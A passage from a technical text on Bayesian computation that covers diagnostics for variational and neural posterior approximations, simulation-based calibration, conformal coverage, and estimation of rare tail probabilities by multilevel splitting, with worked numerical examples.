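| Robust regression, independent factors | 0.34 | 8.4 | < 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Robust regression, full covariance | −0.93 | 0.39 | 0.01 | < 0.01 | 0.93 |

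The bound for the second fit is about 100 times the actual error in the means and larger than the posterior's width. Only the last bound is smaller than the width, in a problem with two coefficients. The bounds do detect one failure that k-hat misses, in the third fit. Independent factors can't represent the strong correlation between the coefficients there, so the covariance is badly wrong although k-hat is only 0.34.

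None of this detects the far mode in the two-mode example. With draws from N(0,1), the estimated H and the bound on the error in the mean are both 0, but the actual error is 0.12. Even if q is a standard t distribution with 40 degrees of freedom, only about one draw in 50 billion exceeds 9.

### When k-hat is a useful check

Yao and colleagues propose using k-hat to test a fit, with q as the proposal. When k-hat is below 0.7, they recommend reweighting the draws, which usually improves the estimates. In logistic regressions with increasingly correlated covariates, errors became large once k-hat passed 0.7. The fit's score on held-out data still improved, because the correlation made prediction easier, so predictive accuracy is a poor check on the posterior.

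On a leukemia dataset with 7,129 features and 72 observations, the variational fit took minutes rather than the hours MCMC needs, but k-hat was 9.8. The fit had missed one mode of a parameter. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that k-hat can fail to detect isolated modes. For example, if a posterior has 80% of its probability in a narrow mode at 0 and 20% in another at 3, a Gaussian fit covers only one of them, yet k-hat is 0.

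They suggest estimating KL(π‖q) with the same weights to detect such a case. This works only if some draws reach the other mode. Their other suggestion, starting several fits from widely spread points, is more promising, but, like R-hat, it requires some idea of how far the posterior extends.

### Models with computable errors

The unknown evidence isn't an obstacle in linear inverse problems with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. For example, an engineer might infer the loads x on a structure from sensor readings y = Gx + noise, where G is a known matrix. Under these assumptions the posterior is also Gaussian, so it has only one mode, and its mean and covariance have exact formulas. The only remaining errors come from shortcuts in the matrix calculations when x has thousands of components.

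Li (2026), in *Data-informed posterior approximation for Bayesian linear inverse problems*, proves that the data change the prior only in a subspace whose dimension is the rank of G. With five sensors and 10,000 unknown loads, at most five directions change. In units where the prior and the noise have variance 1, a direction with signal strength δ has posterior variance 1/(1+δ²). The user can therefore compute the error from ignoring a direction. For δ = 0.1, the variance stays at 1 instead of falling to 0.990.

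Computing G may require a slow simulation. Lie, Scheffels and Ullmann (2026), in *Error bounds for approximate posteriors from likelihood-informed reduced-order models*, replace G with a faster model confined to the informative directions, and bound the resulting errors in the posterior mean and covariance. The approximation is exact once the faster model has as many dimensions as the data inform. These results do not apply directly if a hidden fault can change the load, as in the two-mode example. The posterior is then a mixture with one Gaussian for each combination of faults, and the user can compute it exactly only if there are few enough combinations to list.

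Listing every case also lets us measure exactly how well a variational approximation fits. Li, Golub and Lu (2026), in *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression*, study regressions in which each coefficient may be exactly zero. With ten predictors there are 1,024 possible sets of nonzero coefficients, few enough to sum over. If two predictors are close substitutes, the posterior may include each with probability one half but almost never include both or neither. An approximation that treated the two inclusions as independent, with the same probabilities, would give each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter.

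In their simulations with a correlation of 0.7 between such predictors, the average KL divergence was 0.377 for independent factors and 0.090 for mixtures of up to ten components. But in a harder design with two groups of predictors and a correlation of 0.99, the mixtures still had a total variation error of 0.646 in the probabilities of which grouped predictors to include. The mixtures had a higher ELBO than independent factors on all 550 simulated datasets, including those from the harder design.

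*Regional summaries of Bayesian model uncertainty* (Li, Nguyen and Lu, 2026) handles model spaces too large to list by keeping only some regions and renormalizing. The total variation error then equals the posterior probability of the omitted regions. In the faulty-part example, keeping only "no fault" gives an error of exactly 0.01, the posterior probability of a fault. The paper bounds the omitted probability by estimating each region's total weight from samples. These bounds are valid because a proven upper limit on every weight restricts how much weight the sample could have missed.

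The number of samples needn't grow with the size of the region. If the largest weight in a region is at most e^ρ times the smallest, then N uniform draws estimate the region's total to within a relative error u, except with probability at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2Nu^2}{(e^\rho-1)^2}\right).$$

For ρ = 1, about 214,000 draws are enough to keep the error within 1% with a failure probability of one in a million, even for a region with 2⁵⁰ models. For ρ = 10, the same accuracy would take about 3.5 × 10¹³ draws. The analyst therefore needs to choose regions whose models have similar weights and prove that they do.

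## Checking neural posterior estimators with simulation-based calibration

Neural posterior estimation, the most direct form of amortized inference, trains one network to approximate the posterior for every new observation, whereas variational inference usually fits one posterior at a time. Scientists use it mostly with simulators, which are programs that generate data for given values of the unknowns but provide no formula for the likelihood. Without that formula, analysts can't run standard MCMC or compute importance weights, so they also use simulation to check the network's posteriors.

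### Learning a posterior from simulated pairs

To build the training set, the analyst draws θ from the prior, runs the simulator to get data y, and repeats this many times. The network, often a normalising flow, takes y as input and outputs a distribution q(θ|y) whose density it can compute. Training lowers the average of −ln q(θ|y) over the simulated pairs. Adding and subtracting ln π(θ|y) inside that average gives

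$$\mathbb E_{p(\theta,y)}\left[-\ln q(\theta\mid y)\right]=\mathbb E_{p(y)}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y)\big)\right]+\mathbb E_{p(y)}\left[H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y)\big)\right].$$

H is the entropy of the exact posterior π, the average of −ln π under π. H doesn't depend on the network, so training minimizes the KL divergence from the posterior to the approximation, averaged over the datasets the model can produce.

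Neural posterior estimation minimizes the reverse of the divergence that variational inference minimizes. That divergence penalizes a missing mode far more (0.66 against 0.01 when N(0,1) is the approximation in the two-mode example), but only if the training set contains examples from the missing mode. If one part in a million were faulty, a set of 131,072 simulated parts would contain no faulty part with probability 0.88.

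We can't determine the error from the final training loss because the average entropy is unknown, just as ln Z is unknown for the ELBO. Averaging over datasets also hides large local errors. If the divergence is 100 for one dataset in 10,000, it adds only 0.01 to the loss, and the analyst's own dataset may be one of these.

In *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, Hosseini and Huang (2026) prove an error bound for a related method that learns the prior from data and uses a known likelihood. The Wasserstein-1 error of the posterior is at most a constant times the Wasserstein-2 error of the prior, but the constant depends on the observed data. They only conjecture that the analysis extends to networks trained on simulated pairs.

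### Overconfident credible regions

A 95% credible region is a region with probability 0.95 under the approximate posterior, and analysts usually report the smallest one. Its expected coverage is the probability, over simulated pairs (θ, y), that the region computed from y contains the θ that produced y. The exact posterior has an expected coverage of 0.95. A lower value means the method is overconfident and its regions exclude the true θ too often.

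Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured expected coverage on seven problems, including an epidemic on a grid, a queue, a predator-prey model and the masses of two colliding black holes. They compared two amortized methods, neural posterior estimation and neural ratio estimation, with five that approximate a single posterior. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell matched pairs of θ and y from shuffled ones and converts its output into a likelihood ratio. Of the five single-posterior methods, two keep the parameter values whose simulated data resemble the observed data, and three train networks in rounds. Training sets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations.

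Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Results tended to be worse with small training sets and single-posterior methods, but even the largest training sets did not guarantee coverage. Hermans and colleagues suggest that methods that train in rounds can be overconfident because each round simulates mostly where the current approximation puts its probability. If an early round wrongly excludes a region, later rounds produce few simulations there that could correct the error.

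They also averaged the posteriors of five networks trained separately on the same data. These ensembles consistently had higher coverage than the average single network, but some were still overconfident. When each network trained on a random resample of the data instead, coverage did not always improve.

Testing a single-posterior method requires a new inference run for every simulated dataset. On the problems that all methods shared, Hermans and colleagues used about 2,800 CPU days for each single-posterior method and 200 for each amortized one, even though they tested the single-posterior methods on only 300 datasets and the amortized ones on at least 5,000. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (a 2026 thesis) reprints the study and notes that score-based and other generative methods came later.

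### Ranking the parameter that generated the data

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) checks the whole distribution instead of one region. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe these steps:

1. Draw a parameter θ̃ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset ỹ from θ̃.
3. Run the inference method on ỹ and take L independent draws from its output.
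4. Record the rank of θ̃, which is the number of draws below it, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat all this N times and test whether the ranks are uniform.

The test rests on the two ways of factoring the joint distribution of parameter and data:

$$p(\tilde\theta)\,p(\tilde y\mid\tilde\theta)=p(\tilde y)\,\pi(\tilde\theta\mid\tilde y).$$

The left side describes how the simulation produced the pair. The right side shows that, given ỹ, θ̃ is an exact draw from the posterior, a fact that bidirectional Monte Carlo also uses. If the inference method is exact, θ̃ and its L draws are therefore L + 1 independent draws from one distribution. None of them is more likely than another to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on, so without ties

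$$\Pr(\text{rank}=r\mid\tilde y)=\frac1{L+1},\qquad r=0,\dots,L.$$

This holds for every ỹ, so it also holds on average. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) extends the test to discrete parameters by breaking ties at random.

One simulation can't replace the N repetitions. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that a correct 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, and that Bayesian inference is calibrated only when averaged over the prior.

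Talts and colleagues plot the ranks as a histogram with a band that covers 99% of the variation expected in each bin, and recommend about 20 simulations per bin. A U shape means the computed posteriors are too narrow on average, an upside-down U means they are too wide, and a slope means they are shifted. Draws from a Markov chain need thinning first, because correlated draws produce spikes at both ends of the histogram.

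In tests of simulation-based calibration, the rank histogram immediately showed that a variational fit to a simple linear regression was miscalibrated. For a faster approximation to a model of HIV prevalence, all the histogram's bins stayed within the range expected of a calibrated method after 1,000 simulations, and only the cumulative curve of the ranks showed a small bias.

### How many simulations a missing mode requires

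Suppose every posterior has a far mode of weight w above the main one, and the method always drops it. With probability w, θ̃ lies in the far mode and above all the draws, so it gets the top rank. Otherwise its rank is uniform. With L = 99, there are 100 possible ranks, and the top one has probability

$$w+\frac{1-w}{100}.$$

For N = 1,000, a correct method puts 10 ranks in the top bin on average, and the band runs from 3 to 19. If w = 0.01, the expected count is 19.9, so the bin falls outside the band only about half the time. Even when it does, this is weak evidence of a problem, since a correct method sometimes has one of its 100 bins outside the band. If w = 0.001, the expected count is 11, which is too close to 10 to distinguish.

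The excess in the top bin is about 0.99·N·w, and the random variation has a standard deviation of about √(0.0099·N). The excess reaches three standard deviations when N is about 0.09/w², which is roughly 90,000 simulations for w = 0.001. An amortized network could process these quickly, but MCMC at one minute per dataset would take two months.

Taking more draws per dataset helps, because a correct method then rarely gives θ̃ the top rank. With 9,999 draws, about 5,000 simulations are usually enough to detect a missing mode of weight w = 0.001. But extra draws can't help if no θ̃ comes from the missing mode. Drawing at least one θ̃ from that mode with 95% probability takes about 3/w simulations, which is three million for a weight of 10⁻⁶.

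Coverage tests have the same limitation. With 5,000 test pairs, a missing mode of weight 0.01 lowers the coverage of 95% regions to 0.9405, about three standard errors below the target. At weight 0.001, the drop is a third of a standard error.

### Errors that cancel across datasets

Running more simulations won't reveal a method's errors if they cancel across datasets. Suppose a method ignores the inspection result and always returns the prior for the faulty part. Then θ̃ and the draws all come from the prior, so the ranks of θ̃ among the draws are exactly uniform. Splitting the simulations by inspection result reveals the error.

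| Inspection result | Share of parts | True harm probability | Harm probability under the prior | Share of ranks in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1% |
| Fault found | 10% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 91% |
| All parts | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% |

Modrák and colleagues prove that, in the limit of many simulations, a wrong posterior can pass only if deviations from uniform ranks in some subsets of datasets cancel those in others. If the ranks of a quantity are uniform within every subset, its posterior distribution is exactly right. In practice, splitting the simulations into many subsets leaves too few in each and creates a multiple-testing problem.

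To fix this, they suggest ranking a quantity that depends on both the data and the parameters, and they recommend the likelihood p(ỹ|θ). In the faulty-part example, θ̃ tends to give the simulated inspection result a higher likelihood than a draw from the prior does. As a result, only 1% of the simulations fall in the lowest tenth of the ranks and 19% fall in the highest tenth, an imbalance that a hundred simulations would reveal.

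How quickly the likelihood detects an error depends on the error. Modrák and colleagues tested a two-dimensional Gaussian model with three observations.

- When the method returned the prior, the likelihood exposed it after a handful of simulations.
- When the method ignored one of the three observations, this took about 20 simulations. With 20 observations and one ignored, the joint likelihood showed little even after 1,000, although the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the problem fairly quickly.
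- When each parameter had the right distribution but the correlation was wrong, the ranks of the individual parameters stayed uniform and the likelihood was the first quantity to fail.

In a case from a forum for Stan users, the change-of-variables formula contained an off-by-one error. The error showed up sooner in checks of the first parameter and the prior density than in checks of the likelihood.

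Modrák and colleagues also prove that the ratio of the true posterior density to the computed one always detects an error, but computing this ratio requires the true posterior density. They acknowledge that no finite list of quantities rules out every wrong posterior, but they expect the remaining counterexamples to be contrived. A dropped mode is a more ordinary error, and ranking by the likelihood doesn't make it easier to find. A θ̃ from the missing mode goes to one end of that ranking, just as it does when the analyst ranks by θ.

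Neural posterior estimation usually has no likelihood to rank. Ranking the network's own density q(θ|y) instead is equivalent to the expected-coverage test, which an estimator that returns the prior also passes. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (2023) builds coverage into the training loss, and therefore recommends also checking whether the fitted model predicts the observed data. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (2023) proves that a coverage condition is necessary and sufficient for an accurate posterior, and gives a practical test based on it. Any finite test of such a condition is still limited by the sample sizes above.

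Learned posteriors do sometimes resemble the prior in practice. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 100 datasets of 500 participants each, simulated from a model of decision-making. The table gives the results for one unknown, the variance between participants in the strength of automatic responses. Always guessing the prior mean would give an error of about 1 in the last column.

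| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Error of the estimate, in prior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One network for the whole posterior | 96% | 0.96 |
| Diffusion network that combines results for groups of participants | 40% | 0.91 |
| Learned updates alternating with conventional MCMC updates | 90% | 0.32 |

The method with the best coverage had learned almost nothing about this variance. The diffusion network was badly overconfident, so the problem that Hermans and colleagues found also affects newer methods.

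### Checking inference for the observed data

Talts and colleagues state that calibration gives no guarantee for any single observation. Data like the observed data may be improbable under the prior, as in the example of two sensors whose readings disagree by 30 units, and then hardly any simulations test the estimator on such data.

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) checks the inference for the observed data y_obs by using the posterior as the new prior. The analyst draws θ′ from the computed posterior given y_obs, simulates new data y from θ′, and runs the inference again on y_obs and y together. If the computation is exact, the rank of θ′ among the new posterior draws is uniform, by the same argument as before. In a model with 50 groups of five observations, the inference failed only in a small region of the prior. Ordinary SBC missed the failure even after many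 simulations, but posterior SBC detected it. With an amortized network, the extra computation is negligible.

The starting draws come from the method under test, but Säilynoja and colleagues argue that biased inference is very unlikely to stay consistent as data are added. A sampler trapped in one mode is an exception. For example, suppose the method returns N(0,1) for the faulty part after a clean inspection. Every θ′ then lies near 0, and the method returns N(0,1) again after the second simulated inspection. These answers are exactly right for a model in which no part is faulty, so the ranks are uniform. In ordinary SBC, one simulated part in ten is faulty, so a hundred simulations would reveal the method's error.

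Another approach trains a classifier to tell true pairs of parameter and data from pairs in which the parameter comes from the learned posterior. An accuracy near 50% suggests the posterior is good. But if the method always drops a mode of weight 0.01, even the best possible classifier is right only 50.5% of the time, and separating that from 50% by three standard errors takes about 90,000 test points. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) criticizes the accuracy score because it discards the classifier's confidence. In this example, a few points near 12 that the classifier labels with near certainty would be much stronger evidence than the accuracy score.

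*L-C2ST* (2023) adapts this test to a single observation. It trains one classifier on simulated pairs, then evaluates it only on draws from the learned posterior for the observed data, so it needs no draws from the true posterior. The test is provably consistent under certain assumptions, but according to the paper these never hold in practice, because datasets are finite and the best type of classifier is unknown.

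Evaluating the classifier only on draws from the learned posterior makes a missing mode hard to detect. If the learned posterior is N(0,1) instead of the true two-mode posterior, no draw lies near 12, and the best possible classifier gives nearly every draw a probability of 0.5025 of coming from the learned posterior. The test statistic, the average squared distance from 0.5, is then about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The test is better at finding errors within the region that the draws cover. *Panchromatic characterization of the Y0 brown dwarf WISEP J173835.52+273258.9 using JWST/MIRI* (2025) applies it to the observed spectrum of a cold brown dwarf, because passing a coverage check doesn't guarantee an accurate posterior.

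### Regions with guaranteed coverage

An analyst can also correct the regions. Hermans and colleagues suggest that if a network's 99% regions contain the true parameter 95% of the time, the analyst can report them as 95% regions. Conformal prediction turns this idea into a finite-sample guarantee:

1. Choose a score s(θ,y) that is large when θ fits the learned posterior badly, such as −ln q(θ|y).
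2. Simulate n new pairs from the model and compute their scores.
3. For coverage 1−α, let t be the score that ranks ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th from the smallest.
4. For the observed data, report all θ with s(θ,y) ≤ t.

If the observed pair comes from the same model, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the region contains the true θ with probability at least 1−α, however poor the network is. *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (2023) applies the method to amortized variational posteriors and chooses the candidate network that gives the most efficient regions.

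The guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over all parameters and datasets. If the network returns N(0,1) for every part, then with many simulations the 95% region is −12 to 12 whatever the inspector finds. This region contains the true load for exactly 95% of all parts, but for 99.5% of those with a clean inspection and only 54.5% of those with a detected fault.

*CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) aims for local coverage, and one of its two variants uses regression trees to calibrate separately for different kinds of data. In the example, splitting by inspection result gives a region of −13.6 to 13.6 for parts with a detected fault and −2.05 to 2.05 for the others, each with 95% coverage within its group. Each group's guarantee is still an average over all the datasets in that group.

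Even a valid 95% region gives little information about a small harm probability. The region for clean inspections leaves out the entire far mode and is still valid, because 5% of the probability can lie anywhere outside it. To limit the excluded probability to 10⁻⁶, the analyst needs at least 999,999 calibration pairs. With fewer, no score ranks high enough to serve as t, and the region has to include every θ.

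### Alternating learned and exact updates

For models with thousands of unknowns, Stevenson and colleagues use a Gibbs sampler over blocks of unknowns instead of training one network for the whole posterior. Networks supply the difficult updates, and conventional MCMC handles the rest. The learned updates have no accept-or-reject step, because correcting them would require likelihoods that simulators often can't provide.

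Let D be the KL divergence between the exact and learned updates, averaged over the posterior for the observed data and summed over the learned blocks. If the sampler starts from the exact posterior Π, then after t sweeps its distribution Π_t satisfies

$$d_{TV}(\Pi,\Pi_t)\le\min\left(1,\sqrt{tD/2}\right),$$

because each sweep adds at most D to the divergence. The bound grows with t, so it gives no information about the long run. Stevenson and colleagues prove that no bound based on D alone could do so. However small D is, the sampler's long-run distribution can be almost entirely wrong.

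Their counterexample has two unknowns, a and b, each either 0 or 1. For one value of its free parameter, the posterior probabilities are approximately as follows.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| a = 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 |

The network updates a, and the update of b is exact. The network's update is also exact when b = 0, but when b = 1 it sets a to 1 with probability 0.999999 instead of 0.5. Since b is 1 with probability only 0.002, this error matters little on average, and D is about 0.012.

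An exact sampler that reaches b = 1 typically leaves within a few sweeps, since a soon becomes 0 and b then almost always returns to 0. With the learned update, a almost always stays at 1, and so does b. The sampler enters this state about once in 1,000 sweeps and takes about 500,000 sweeps to leave. In the long run it spends 99.8% of its time at b = 1, although the posterior probability of b = 1 is only 0.2%. If harm means b = 0, its estimate of the harm probability eventually approaches 0.002, when the true value is 0.998. A run of a hundred sweeps from b = 0 would probably look right, and a longer run would be less accurate.

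Stevenson and colleagues found such errors less worrying in their experiments on real data. They compared their sampler with an exact Gibbs sampler on a model of school mathematics scores with 21,757 unknowns. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of draws apart when it saw only the global parameters (50.8% accuracy), but it reached 76.4% when it saw all the unknowns. When they compared their sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a model of bicycle rentals at 200 stations, the accuracies were 62% and 100%, probably because of a small but consistent bias in the station-level parameters. These comparisons needed a reference sampler, which is seldom available for a model that exists only as a simulator.

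## Estimating small tail probabilities

Probabilities as small as 10⁻⁶ are a problem for other inference methods as well as conformal regions. Analysts usually tune and test these other methods on means and variances, which barely depend on such rare events.

### Absolute and relative error

A total variation bound limits the absolute error. If q is within total variation distance d of the posterior π, then for any event A

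$$\pi(A)\le q(A)+d.$$

Suppose d is 0.01 and n independent draws from q contain no harm. With 95% confidence, q(A) is below about 3/n, so the analyst can claim a harm probability of at most 3/n + 0.01. This bound is 0.013 for a thousand draws and 0.010003 for a million, and it never falls below 0.01. More draws reduce the uncertainty about q(A) but not d, the distance between q and π. A claim of 10⁻⁶ could therefore be too low by a factor of 10,000.

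The relative error is the error divided by the true probability. An absolute bound controls it only if d is much smaller than the probability in question. This is affordable when d shrinks geometrically, as in Rosenthal's proof for the pump failures, where 664 steps brought it below 10⁻⁷. A bound on the density ratio controls the relative error directly. If π/q is at most R everywhere, then π(A) is at most R·q(A), however rare A is. A limit on the variance χ² of π/q under q gives something in between:

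$$|\pi(A)-q(A)|\le\sqrt{\chi^2\,q(A)}.$$

If χ² = 10⁻⁴ and q(A) = 10⁻⁶, the harm probability is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Analysts seldom have a proven limit on either χ² or q(A).

### How many draws a rare event needs

If an event has probability p, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1−p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This is 5% when np is about 3, so if no events occur in n draws, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. A limit of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes three million draws without an event. If the chance that the limit is wrong must be one in a million instead of 5%, the 3 becomes 13.8, and the same limit takes about 14 million draws. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 7 trillion, because it doesn't use the fact that a rare event's frequency varies little between samples.

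The true probability p must be well below the limit for this to work. Three million draws contain at least one event 95% of the time if p is exactly 10⁻⁶, and 26% of the time if p is 10⁻⁷.

Estimating p takes more draws than bounding it. The relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so a 10% error requires about 100 events, or 10⁸ draws when p is 10⁻⁶.

A Markov chain needs more steps than independent sampling because its events come in clusters. If a cluster lasts c steps on average, a run of n steps misses every cluster with probability of about e^(−np/c), and the upper limit on p rises from 3/n to 3c/n. With c = 50, a limit of 10⁻⁶ takes 150 million steps without an event, and estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ with a 10% error takes about 10¹⁰ steps. In the two-mode example, the Metropolis chain stays in the far mode for about 1.4 million steps at a time. After a million steps without harm,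 the formula for independent draws gives a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶, but the corrected limit exceeds 1. A run without events provides no estimate of c.

Tail-ESS doesn't fill this gap, because it covers the 5% and 95% quantiles, and events beyond either one happen about once in 20 draws. A tail-ESS of 400 implies a relative standard error of 22% for a probability of 0.05. With the same effective sample size, the standard error for a probability of 10⁻⁶ would be 50 times the probability itself. Vehtari and colleagues also propose a local version for any chosen quantile, but it needs draws on both sides of that quantile.

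### How each method distorts the tail

Variational inference with a normalising flow usually approximates the posterior by stretching a standard normal distribution. Suppose the flow maps 0 to 0 and never stretches a distance by more than a factor of 2. An output more than 10 from 0 must then come from an input more than 5 from 0, so the flow gives such outputs a probability of at most 6 × 10⁻⁷. If the posterior is a standard Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, their true probability is 0.0021. For outputs more than 100 from 0, the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the flow gives less than 10⁻⁵⁴⁴.

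A normalizing flow with limits on both stretching and shrinking can't turn a light tail into a heavy one, however long it is trained. *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025) describes the general theorem. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) shows that several popular architectures satisfy the stretching limit under mild conditions, and its method starts from a heavy-tailed distribution instead. The 2025 paper argues that the layers that mix variables then blur the differences between the variables' tails. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) adds a final transformation that produces heavy tails of adjustable weight.

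Langevin methods have a different problem with heavy tails. For the same Student t posterior, the gradient pulls a chain at θ toward the center with strength 4θ/(3+θ²), which fades as θ grows. With a step size of 0.01, a chain at 100 needs about 170,000 steps to return to the center, versus about 460 for an N(0,1) posterior. *Anchored Langevin Algorithms* (2025) warns that standard Langevin methods, with or without the accept-or-reject step, may fail to explore such tails at all. *Ergodic Central limit theorem for subgeometric Markov chains* (2025) finds that the unadjusted algorithm reproduces the tail's rate of decay but converges slowly. For some averages the central limit theorem fails, so the usual standard errors are invalid.

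*Underdamped Anchored Langevin Dynamics* (2026) measured bias on Student t targets in up to ten dimensions. Anchoring keeps the pull toward the center from fading and speeds up motion in the tails. With a step size of 0.01, it cut the Wasserstein-2 error by a factor of 9 to 80 wherever the comparison was possible. Wasserstein distance doesn't bound a tail probability without a margin, so this is only indirect evidence about rare events. In *Lévy Langevin Monte Carlo for sampling from heavy-tailed target distributions*, Behme and Lütke Schwienhorst (2025) replace the Gaussian noise with random jumps and prove exponential convergence, even when the target has separated modes.

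Training on simulated pairs gives a network few examples from the tail. In *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference*, Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues (2020) trained a flow to approximate the posterior of a Gaussian model, then estimated the probability that the unknown exceeds a threshold between 0 and 5. Even large samples from the network typically contained no draw beyond the threshold, so the estimate was 0. With a threshold of 2.5, the middle of that range, and an observation of 0, about two in every 10,000 draws from the exact posterior would exceed the threshold, so the learned tail was probably too thin as well.

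### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting, which reliability engineers call subset simulation, expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. The user picks thresholds T₁ < T₂ < … < T_K and a score R(θ) that measures how close θ is to harm, where harm means R(θ) ≥ T_K.

1. Draw N particles from the posterior, or from an approximation to it.
2. Record the fraction of particles that reach the next threshold and discard the rest.
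3. Copy survivors at random until there are N particles again.
4. Move each particle by several Metropolis steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to T_K and multiply the fractions.

A probability of 10⁻⁶ can be split into six levels, each with a conditional probability of 10%, and estimated as their product. With 1,000 independent draws per level, the relative standard error of the product is 23%. This takes 6,000 draws, while plain sampling would need 18 million for the same relative error.

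Friedli and Linde (2024), in *Rare event probability estimation for groundwater inverse problems*, applied splitting to a posterior. In their first example, they infer the conductivity of the ground from seven water-level sensors and estimate the probability that flow exceeds a limit. They draw posterior particles with sequential Monte Carlo, then use splitting to raise the flow threshold in 100 steps. With 200 particles and 550,000 simulations per run, the estimates had a mean of 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ and a relative spread of 0.35 across ten runs. For 100 equally likely levels and independent particles, the theoretical relative spread is about 0.33.

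The event never occurred in ten Metropolis chains of a million steps each. After 140,000 steps, three of the chains would have passed an R-hat limit of 1.2 with an estimated probability of 0. For a less extreme flow limit, the two methods both gave 2.45 × 10⁻³ with about the same computation and precision, so splitting saves computation only when the event is rare.

Choosing the thresholds during the run introduced a large error. With 40 particles and thresholds that let 95% of them survive each level, the estimates averaged about 200 times those from reruns with the same thresholds fixed in advance. An estimate near 10⁻⁶ takes about 270 levels, so a 2% overestimate at each level is enough to explain the factor. Friedli and Linde therefore advise against adaptive thresholds unless the user checks them with fixed-threshold reruns.

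### Unbiased estimates and proven relative error

Adaptive thresholds don't always cause bias. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove that a version of adaptive multilevel splitting for paths of a Markov chain is unbiased for any score and any number of particles. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, also prove unbiasedness when each replacement particle is an exact draw from beyond the current threshold. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains that existing implementations for continuous-time processes are generally biased. For a posterior, the harm probability is a ratio, and dividing by an estimate of the normalizing constant Z usually introduces some bias.

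An unbiased estimate is right on average, but a typical run can still be far too low. As with the annealed estimates of Z, Markov's inequality bounds only the chance of a large overestimate. This gives a lower limit on the harm probability, but a safety claim needs an upper limit.

With exact, independent draws at every level, Chebyshev's inequality gives a certified error bound. If each of six levels has probability 0.1 and the analyst takes 10,000 draws at each, the estimate is within 33% of the truth with 95% confidence, so the true probability is at most 1.5 times the estimate. Metropolis moves don't produce exact draws. To use them in a proof, the analyst would have to bound, for each threshold, the mixing time among the points above it.

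### Routes that splitting misses

That mixing time can be very long if harm can occur in several ways. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, considers a system that fails if u₁ > 4 or u₂ > 5, where u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normal variables. The failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from u₁. The score is based on the smaller of two safety margins. The margin for u₁ falls slowly until u₁ reaches 3.5 and then quickly, while the margin for u₂ falls quickly until u₂ reaches 2 and then slowly.

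When each level keeps 10% of the points, the first level contains those with u₁ above 1.65 or u₂ above 1.62, about half on each route. The next level requires u₁ above 3.73 or u₂ above 2.33. An average of 0.5 out of 500 particles reach it through u₁, and in about 60% of runs none do. Those runs continue along u₂ and return about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low. The points also move the wrong way in Breitung's illustration. The estimate can still be unbiased, because the occasional run that keeps a particle on the u₁ route returns a value far too high.

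Two of Breitung's other examples are less convincing. In one, Breitung reports a hundredfold underestimate after a change in the formula for one margin, but the printed formula still ranks nearly all points in the right order. In the other, the event has four symmetric routes, and only nine of 50 runs found all four. Missing a route need not distort the estimate, because the fractions are the same on every route. It would matter if the routes differed, and an analyst who treats the score as a black box can't tell which case applies. Repeated runs that all follow the same route also agree, so a small spread between runs, such as Friedli and Linde's, doesn't rule out a missed route.

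Splitting can expose a missed mode even when its estimate is wrong. In the two-mode example, suppose all 1,000 initial particles lie near 0 and the score is θ itself. The rising thresholds push the particles toward the barrier. With 20 Metropolis steps per level, most have crossed it by the time the product has fallen to roughly 10⁻⁷, and nearly all of those then survive to the threshold of 9. The run returns a probability near 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.01, but its final particles cluster around 12. An analyst who looks at them will find the missing mode and can start new chains there.

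### Separate proposals for numerator and denominator

Rainforth and colleagues write the harm probability as a ratio of two integrals,

$$\pi(A)=\frac{\int_A p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}.$$

Self-normalised importance sampling estimates the numerator and denominator from the same draws. A proposal close to the posterior estimates the denominator well but puts almost no draws in A, while one concentrated on A estimates the denominator poorly. The best proposal puts half its draws in A, which gives a relative error of about 2/√N for a rare event. But constructing that proposal requires knowing the harm probability.

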